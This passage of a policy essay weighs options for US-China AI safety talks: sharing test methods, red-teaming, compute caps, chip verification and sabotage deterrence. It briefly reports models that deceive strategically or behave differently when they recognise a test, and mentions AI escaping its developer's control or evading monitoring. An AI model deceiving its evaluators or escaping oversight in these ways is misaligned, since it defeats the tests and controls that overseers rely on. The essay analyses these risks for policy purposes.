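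McGuire also wants tighter export controls, yet he agrees the safety talks should leave them out. A practical strength of the parallel approach is that people who disagree about chips can support the same meetings. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejects an arms-control approach for a different reason. At a Brookings event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

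The parallel approach still requires some reciprocity. Washington would soon lose interest if American specialists shared methods and their Chinese counterparts offered only talking points. Knight and Singer acknowledge that China must invest in technical capacity to make the exchange worthwhile.

### Confidence without trust

Sheehan argues that technical conversations can give each government confidence in the other's understanding of a risk, without requiring trust in its intentions. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and tried to build safeguards against it.

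Suppose an American specialist asks how Chinese laboratories test a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Someone who has worked on the problem can describe the attempts that failed instead of falling back on general principles. Combined with a realistic view of Chinese interests, a good answer would help American officials predict what China might do, but it would not prove that a laboratory will delay a profitable release after a bad result.

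The current record of Chinese safety testing is probably mixed. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 large language models for seven kinds of frontier risk, according to Knight and Singer. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive strategically. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release over about a year, according to a September column in Jewish World Review.

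Sheehan argues, plausibly, that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it is racing recklessly. But if talks showed that the other side's testing was poor, they would confirm that fear and could make the race worse. Even evidence of good testing would leave developers with the same commercial reasons to hurry. Sheehan accepts that safety work in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

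### What the specialists would exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of dangers that specialists can treat as technical problems. A model might help someone attack computer systems or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. An unreliable model might also damage critical infrastructure, for example by writing defective code. For each danger, the two sides would compare how they test for it before release and how they reduce it.

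One of the main methods is *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses. Another is the wet-lab proxy study, in which researchers with different levels of skill carry out harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones in a secure laboratory. Some have a model's help and others use only published literature, and the organisers measure how much the model helps.

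Knight and Singer would let the two countries discuss how to look for dangers, but not their exact findings. Their rule divides particular subjects as follows.

| Subject | What to exchange | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How to organise teams, use other models as attackers and test agents inside applications | The specific tactics that make a model misbehave |
| Biological and chemical tests | Laboratory security and harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments | How experts draw help from a model, and the dangerous knowledge itself |
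| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what an agent may do and restrictions on use | Methods that need access to a model's inner workings |

At the Brookings event, Sheehan added some newer problems: how to test for loss of control, how to test models that may recognise an evaluation, and how to build *sandboxes* (sealed test environments) that actually contain a model. Sandboxes look like an especially good subject for exchange. If an American company explained to a Chinese one how to avoid accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet, as happened at Anthropic, it would lose little and both countries would be safer.

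Open-weight models are a harder subject because users can strip out the safeguards without the developer knowing, and nobody has solved this problem. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to work on it together. There is some interest in China, where an article in the state-owned China Daily proposed joint red-team exercises and research into how to stop people from modifying models to bypass safeguards.

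MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press China to restrict open-weight models. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The American government also encourages open models at home, so it would be asking China for something it does not ask of its own companies.

They would also keep export controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models out of the discussions. Access became contentious after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic shared the model with outside organisations to help them find and repair weaknesses in their software, and the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese specialists may well ask why they should discuss tests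 for hacking ability with a country that will not let them use its best defensive tool.

### The sharing test

Some safety methods also make a model more capable, and a government has to decide which of these to share with a rival. In Sheehan's example, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a method that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If a direct technical exchange seems too risky, specialists can discuss general approaches to testing without sharing the details.

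Suppose a model answers 200 out of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a new method reduces this to 150, a drop of 25 percent. Suppose the method also raises the model's score on a test of ability from 50 to 51, a gain of 2 percent. Nobody can measure safety and capability on the same scale, so comparing these percentages can illustrate a judgement about the method but cannot settle it.

An official would still need to know what the numbers measure. Preventing fifty answers about making pathogens matters far more than preventing fifty about shoplifting, and one more point on a hacking test may matter more than several on a translation test. The official should also ask whether the rival already has the method or could soon find it, because withholding it would then bring little advantage.

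A content filter that runs separately from the model would probably pass the test easily, since it blocks some answers without adding to the model's abilities. A technique for bringing out a model's best performance at hacking would probably fail. Testers need such techniques to learn how dangerous a model could become, but someone who wants a better hacking tool can use them too.

### Which research gives the most away

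Sheehan's test applies to one method at a time. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares whole areas of research by whether cooperation in each would advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm.

Of the four areas, verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is shared software and computing power, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks as follows:

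| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

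These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Singer is a co-author. They still pose a problem for the parallel approach, because Sheehan names tests for dangerous capabilities as one of the most valuable things to share, and evaluations are among the riskier areas. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the risk with the finding that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. That instruction helps testers find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it also helps developers build a better model.

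Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what everyone already knows. For the same reason, they may add little to safety at a laboratory that is already careful, though they could help a careless one more. Even in this area, Bucknall and colleagues note, governments and companies have used international standards to advance their own interests.

The two countries could still work on parts of testing that reveal less. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common software for running evaluations and ways to check whether a model's training data included the test questions. They also think it would be less risky for rivals to cooperate on evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI than on testing the models directly. This fits Knight and Singer's rule of sharing test methods but not results.

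### The safety-lock argument

Supporters of sharing often mention *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Both countries gained if a rogue officer could not start a war. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

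RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a warning from the same history. When American policymakers considered sharing the locks with Pakistan, they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. Each weapon would have been safer against unauthorised use, but the overall danger of nuclear war might have grown. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster when given "seatbelts and brakes".

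More reliable AI could similarly lead China to use it in riskier places, including its armed forces. RAND sees three dangers for the United States. China could become a stronger competitor. It could deploy somewhat safer but still unreliable systems in its military, where they might set off a crisis. Or it could come to depend on AI so heavily that an accident would spread beyond its borders.

If a safety method cuts accidents per mission by Sheehan's 25 percent, and commanders then use the system for a third more missions, the total number of accidents stays the same. If they double the missions, accidents rise by half, and the method would have made the world more dangerous even if it added nothing to the model's abilities.

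RAND also doubts that anyone can separate safety from capability cleanly:

- Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, but the same technique can train it to follow Communist Party ideology.
- A test of hacking ability can serve as training material for hacking.
- Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips.

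One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. But the lead has narrowed since then. China Daily reported in October 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 15 percent earlier in the year. Researchers in the two countries also publish together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

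A better reply is to choose carefully which safety methods to share. The seatbelt problem is most serious for methods that make AI more reliable in general, because armies need that reliability. A filter that blocks help with making a pathogen does not make a drone more reliable. The problem also arises only if unreliability is what keeps commanders from using AI systems. If they would use the systems anyway for fear of falling behind, greater reliability would simply mean fewer accidents. There is no good public evidence on which is true of the Chinese armed forces, so it makes sense to keep methods with obvious military uses out of the exchange.

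RAND still favours cooperation between the two countries, starting with less technical subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute, though it admits that some of these could have a seatbelt effect too. It also finds that earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on nuclear locks, while a lack of such contact hindered US cooperation with China and Pakistan. American and Chinese AI experts may therefore need to build ties before sharing becomes urgent.

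### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion moved from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

Both governments could send technical specialists together with officials who have the authority to continue the work, but this may not be enough if the mismatch between the delegations was deliberate. Knight and Singer say the Chinese diplomats were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. If Beijing chose its delegation to discuss those subjects, sending different people would not have made the meeting succeed.

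The September 2026 arrangement put sufficiently senior officials in charge but left open who would provide the expertise. Because Bessent and He Lifeng also negotiate trade, they may be tempted to ask for something in return for cooperation on safety. Separate working groups of specialists, reporting to Bessent and He but with no power to trade concessions, would reduce that temptation.

Many of the people best able to staff such groups work outside government. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants to draw on companies' technical knowledge while allowing for their commercial interests. He and Knight suggest members of the China AI Safety and Development Association for the Chinese side. The association is a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Britain's AI Security Institute could help keep technical discussions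 going when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

### What unofficial talks have achieved

*Track II* talks take place outside government, among scholars, former officials and companies. Sheehan would use them for less sensitive subjects. They have the longest record of any US-China contact on AI safety. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS have worked together on AI since October 2019, and Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen discussions since 2023, according to the column in Jewish World Review.

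Meetings between Western and Chinese experts have produced joint statements, research agendas and personal contacts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of such meetings among scientists, has issued several consensus statements, and one meeting recommended research on verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how an American group tested possible frameworks with Chinese counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 Beijing summit. The institute sees these discussions as groundwork for serious official talks, though the presidents might have agreed to a dialogue without them.

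It is hard to find a case in which Track II talks changed how a company tests its models. The talks also did not prevent the failure in Geneva, which came more than four years after Brookings and CISS began their work. Participants can explain a problem to their governments, but they cannot order a laboratory to share its methods or promise that an official will attend the next meeting. Kyle Chan of Brookings puts great weight on official dialogue, even if limited, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

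## The case for verified mutual limits

A hotline and an exchange of test methods leave each country free to build whatever it likes, which people who want mutual limits see as the problem. If a model can escape its developer's control, or help build a stronger successor faster than anyone can check it, a call afterwards comes too late. Better tests help only if developers are willing to stop when they get a bad result.

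A country that stops AI development alone may gain little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without other countries, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. So they want Washington and Beijing to stop together, bring in other countries and check each other's compliance, since neither would trust the other's promises.

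Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear plants to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. The experts' estimates are guesses, because nobody has data on such an event. A much lower figure would still justify some limits, though perhaps not expensive ones.

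The newsletter article *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down without China, because it is the only country able to produce a frontier model. Whether that would work depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A lead of that size could allow a delay of a few months, but not one lasting the decades that MIRI has in mind.

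### Red lines on use

A red line on use bars a government from certain uses of AI without restricting AI developers. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the only clear example so far between the United States and China. The two governments could also promise not to let AI systems attack each other's power grids or hospitals, and not to use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

The two countries would give up little by making the last promise, since both have already joined the treaties that ban those weapons. They would give up more by making the cyber promise, because they spy on each other's networks and the same break-in can be used for spying or sabotage.

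Such promises do not cover a model that causes damage without orders from any government. Chinese and Western scientists tried to address that danger in March 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or greatly help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. Because these limits apply to what a system can do, a government would have to control what its companies build in order to keep them.

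### Slowing the pace

Much of the recent concern is about AI systems that do AI research. If each model helps build a better one, a process engineers call *recursive self-improvement*, progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the first 1,134 people to sign, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

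The signatories argued that no single company or country could slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet. Their central request does not name China, but their argument implies that an international effort must include the other leading AI power. The letter also did not define what it means to "pace" research, which the policy analysts Fist and Khan thought was necessary before people could judge the proposal.

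Amodei has since given part of an answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that companies had to slow the growth of its capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed American legislation that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training or internal use, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could block a model's training or release if safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities.

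Parekh reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

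Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, and a 90-day wait would add about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. The longer wait would therefore give researchers some time for testing, but probably not enough to solve a hard scientific problem.

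On China, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which lists three bills on chips that Amodei supports.

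Amodei's proposed legislation would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so it is not yet a mutual limit. The chip controls would hold Chinese companies back with or without Beijing's agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had attacked the September essay, in which Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Beijing is unlikely to accept a slower pace proposed by someone who wants to keep China behind, but it might accept the same pace in a deal between the two governments.

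### A halt

Scher and colleagues propose the most complete agreement, which is also far stricter. They measure a training run's size in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Countries would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The ban would apply to models smaller than some already in use. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop AI for particular purposes such as self-driving cars. But nobody could train a stronger general model until AI safety research was a strong field with years of success. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

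China and the United States would have equal standing in the scheme. They would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other countries, and each could check compliance independently instead of relying on an international body. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. However, they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more than the scheme would.

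The agreement would restrict research as well as training. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so a limit on computing power alone would become less effective over time. A single discovery can cut the requirement even more than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

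A government needs a very strong reason to ban research into a general technology, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest building up to one in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their plan and the crisis-channel proposals could therefore start with the same steps, although many supporters of a hotline would not support the later stages.

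### What the two countries could limit

Computing power is the easiest quantity to limit before a model exists. A developer can calculate the FLOP for a training run in advance, and the chips are physical objects that others can count. But computing power is becoming a less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have restricted those models.

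Tested capabilities, such as whether a model can run a cyberattack from start to finish, are closer to what people fear. The two countries could agree to stop when a model passed a particular test, but the dangerous model would then already exist, and someone could steal or misuse it. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, and a developer near the limit would have a reason to run weak tests.

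Pachocki has proposed a third quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of log p(correct next token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Engineers also call this quantity *pretraining loss* because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

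Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

Negotiators would have to act quickly to use that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, OpenAI would cross a range 0.02 wide in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old rate. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own computer code, so the exact rates may not hold for other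 text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

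Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse without making a model weaker. A cap would give them a reason to do this, whereas companies that cheat on tests usually want to look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but they might struggle to distinguish a subtler change in the training data from a legitimate choice.

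Kaplan's third worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore combine loss with measures of a finished model's general ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

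Scores are also hard to compare between companies, though this is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the score. Counting characters instead of tokens would remove much of the problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text. They support the cap despite its faults because companies could improve a standard once they had one.

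The proposal to cap perplexity is aimed mainly at American companies, and a cap would be much harder to enforce between Washington and Beijing. An inspector would have to run a rival's most secret model on a chosen text and be sure it was the real one. The inspector might also need to read the training code and data to look for tricks. Counting chips is less intrusive, so computing power is probably the better basis for a first agreement, even though it measures danger less well.

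### How one side would check the other

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to make in secret. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips, tracking each new one from the factory and monitoring how owners use them. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Does it exist yet? |
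|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Big sites, including those under construction | Small or disguised sites, and what a site is doing | Few, because the owner need not cooperate | Yes. Intelligence agencies and private researchers do it |
| Accounting for chips | Chips missing from the declared total | Smuggled chips and those from undeclared factories | Who owns how many chips, including armed forces | Partly. Sellers keep records, but the two countries share no register |
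| Checking what a cluster was used for | Large training runs at a known site | Runs elsewhere, and training that resembles ordinary use | Possibly model designs and customers' data | Only in early forms |
| Inspections | Hidden equipment, tampering and false records | Sites the inspectors do not know about or cannot enter | Layout, hardware and security of a site | For nuclear and chemical sites, but not for AI |
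| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Whatever the witness knows | Within some countries, but not between these two |

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building, a strong power supply and cooling equipment. Analysts can use satellite images of the construction and the cooling units to estimate how many chips the site could run, but they cannot tell from the images whether those chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

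Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could start accounting for chips at the factory, recording each one as it leaves the production line. However, China now makes some of its own AI chips, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into those factories too.

Older chips are harder to track because companies have already sold and resold them across many countries. Scher and colleagues would trace them through sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, electricity use and surprise inspections. They argue that older chips will still matter when new ones provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside the system, however small their share. They would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022, to be kept at monitored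 sites.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are doing. In most large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers' questions separately. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups, or limit the cables connecting them so that a site could serve customers but not train a large model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model trained this way spends much of its training time producing answers, as it would for customers.

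A more exact check would use records of the training run. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. An inspector could then pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on trusted chips and see whether the result matched. This would show that the declared run took place as described, but an inspector with access to the copies could steal the model. To prevent that, the check would need to run on a sealed computer that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the results matched.

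Engineers may eventually build chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their computations and report only whether they stayed within the limit. Scher and colleagues think this technology is still at an early stage and that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Without that access, an owner could decline to install the monitoring software or secretly keep some chips elsewhere.

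Banned research can take place in an office with a few computers, so hardware checks would miss much of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough that the two countries could interview many of them and notice if leading researchers suddenly stopped publishing. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to Americans would risk prison, as would an American who revealed a classified one. An agreement would have to make such reports legal, and potential informants would have to trust their government to honour it.

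### A training run in numbers

Nvidia's B200, a chip that many data centres now use, can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. Training rarely uses more than about half of that. At half the peak rate, one chip would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a day and take about 514,000 days to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling.

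| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 51 days | 10,000 | 100 |
| Power | 20 megawatts | 0.2 megawatts |
| Sites of seven chips needed to hide the run | 1,429 | 15 |
| Approximate cost of the hidden hardware | $715 million | $7.5 million |

The last two rows assume that a government divides the run among sites just small enough to avoid monitoring. Seven B200s do about as much work as 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Each site would draw about 14 kilowatts, the same as two home chargers for electric cars, and satellites would not detect it. The sites would have to exchange data over ordinary networks. If the slow connections halved the run's speed, it would take 103 days instead of 51.

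Power consumption and satellite pictures would not reveal this kind of cheating, so the chip register would have to be very accurate. If it covered a million B200s and 1 percent were unaccounted for, those 10,000 chips would be enough for the larger run.

Under MIRI's limit, the agreement could work even if inspectors missed many small violations. A secret 10^24 FLOP training run on 100 chips would give a government a model somewhat like existing ones, unless it had also found better algorithms. To get well ahead, it would probably need something closer to the larger run, and 1,429 secret sites with staff, repairs and network connections would be much harder to hide than 15.

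The margin would shrink if research continued. At the historical rate of improvement, a result that takes 100 chips today would take about one chip after four years. Hardware verification would then fail even with a perfect register of large data centres. This is the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on research.

A developer could also split a run over time by registering 100 jobs of 10^24 FLOP, each starting from the previous job's model, for a total of 10^26. Inspectors could prevent this by counting all the computing power that went into a model and its predecessors. They would also need a rule for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, giving it much of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the computing power.

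### Why a promise about weapons is harder to check

Limits on training runs would be difficult to verify, but inspectors could at least count chips. A promise to keep humans in control of weapons would be harder to verify because there is almost nothing similar to count. The same drone may need an officer's approval before it fires or choose its own target, depending on a software setting that a crew could change within hours of an inspection.

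Inspectors could show that some weapons break the promise. A drone that flies out of radio range and has no receiver cannot receive permission to fire. But finding a receiver would not prove that an officer will use it, or will have more than a few seconds to decide. In a war, with the enemy jamming radio signals, commanders would be strongly tempted to let the drone act alone.

To check more closely, each country would have to show the other its targeting software and how it transmits orders. These are among an army's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy could use them to deceive or disable a weapon. Records made after an attack would help only if the other side could be sure nobody had edited them. The problem is worse for nuclear forces, because a country that revealed how a launch order reaches its missiles might show its enemy how to block one.

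The Shenzhen understanding about military decisions would therefore rest mostly on trust, even if Beijing confirmed it. It could still do some good. Officers in both countries might write it into their own rules and refuse to buy weapons that break them, and each government could watch the other's exercises for signs that commanders had stopped waiting for human approval. But neither could plan its defence assuming that the other was keeping the promise.

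### What happens after a violation

When inspectors report cheating, governments have to decide what to do about it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, countries could use other means to disrupt the violator's project. The United States and China would be the main enforcers, an arrangement that works reasonably well against a small country but much less well against either of them.

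The other difficulty is how quickly a government could break the agreement. If it expelled the inspectors from a monitored site with 100,000 B200s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days, while sanctions usually take months to hurt. Arms-control specialists call the time a violator needs the *breakout time*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries could extend it to a decade or more by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI and governments would be less likely to sign.

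*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a harsher form of enforcement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue in it that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming dominance through AI. If the United States or China tried to gain it, the other would sabotage the project, at first by spying and covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter both countries from trying.

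They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already partly describes the situation. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities. This approach requires no treaty, so it appeals to people who doubt that Washington and Beijing could negotiate one.

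Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate against an unmistakable attack. Under the sabotage doctrine, a state would have to strike first, at a project whose purpose and progress it could only estimate. An attempt to gain dominance might look like ordinary commercial work until very late, particularly if it depended on better algorithms instead of a huge new data centre.

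Sabotage might also achieve little. A bomb can destroy chips, but the researchers and copies of the model may be elsewhere, and a country with many data centres could resume the training run at another site. If its leaders believed they were weeks from a decisive advantage, they might accept the damage and continue. They might also treat an attack on their territory as the start of a war.

The doctrine would also make accidents more dangerous. If American and Chinese officials expect sabotage, they are more likely to blame it for a failed cooling system or a stray AI agent on a government server, and less likely to believe the other side when it calls on the incident line to explain the accident.

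The two governments would still need verification if they relied on the threat of sabotage. Each would need to know where the other's large data centres are and roughly what they are used for, or it would not know when to act. Inspections could provide some of that knowledge with less risk of error than spying. Each government would also have a reason to let inspectors in, because inspections would give it a way to show that a data centre was not part of a rush for dominance.

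## The case for protecting the American lead first

The halt MIRI proposes would end the American lead in AI, and many people in Washington consider that reason enough to reject it. They expect advanced AI to determine which country has the stronger armed forces and the richer economy. They also think a wide lead makes the United States safer, because its developers have time to be careful and its diplomats have something to bargain with. The United States would lose both advantages if it held back and China did not.

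Members of both parties hold this view. In November 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution in favour of American dominance in AI. Coons said that the country's "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race", according to *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The following spring Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on chip sales with three Democrats among its co-sponsors. Banks said in a press release (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that the winner of the AI arms race "will determine the future of global military superiority".

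Banks gave a more specific reason for haste in a 13 May letter to Bessent and four other officials, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight to address emerging national security risks* (2026). He wrote that America "must reach this threshold before the PRC", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors. If such a threshold exists, a lead of a few months at the right moment could become permanent. If progress is more gradual, whoever comes second can still catch up, and the United States risks less by slowing down for a while.

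People who want to protect the American lead disagree about talking to China. Chris McGuire would discuss safety while making the lead as wide as possible. Jake Sullivan and Scott Bessent would compete and manage shared dangers at the same time. Others regard talks, or at least agreements, as a trap.

### Widen the lead, then negotiate

McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and previously worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. He set out his plan in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the Beijing summit.

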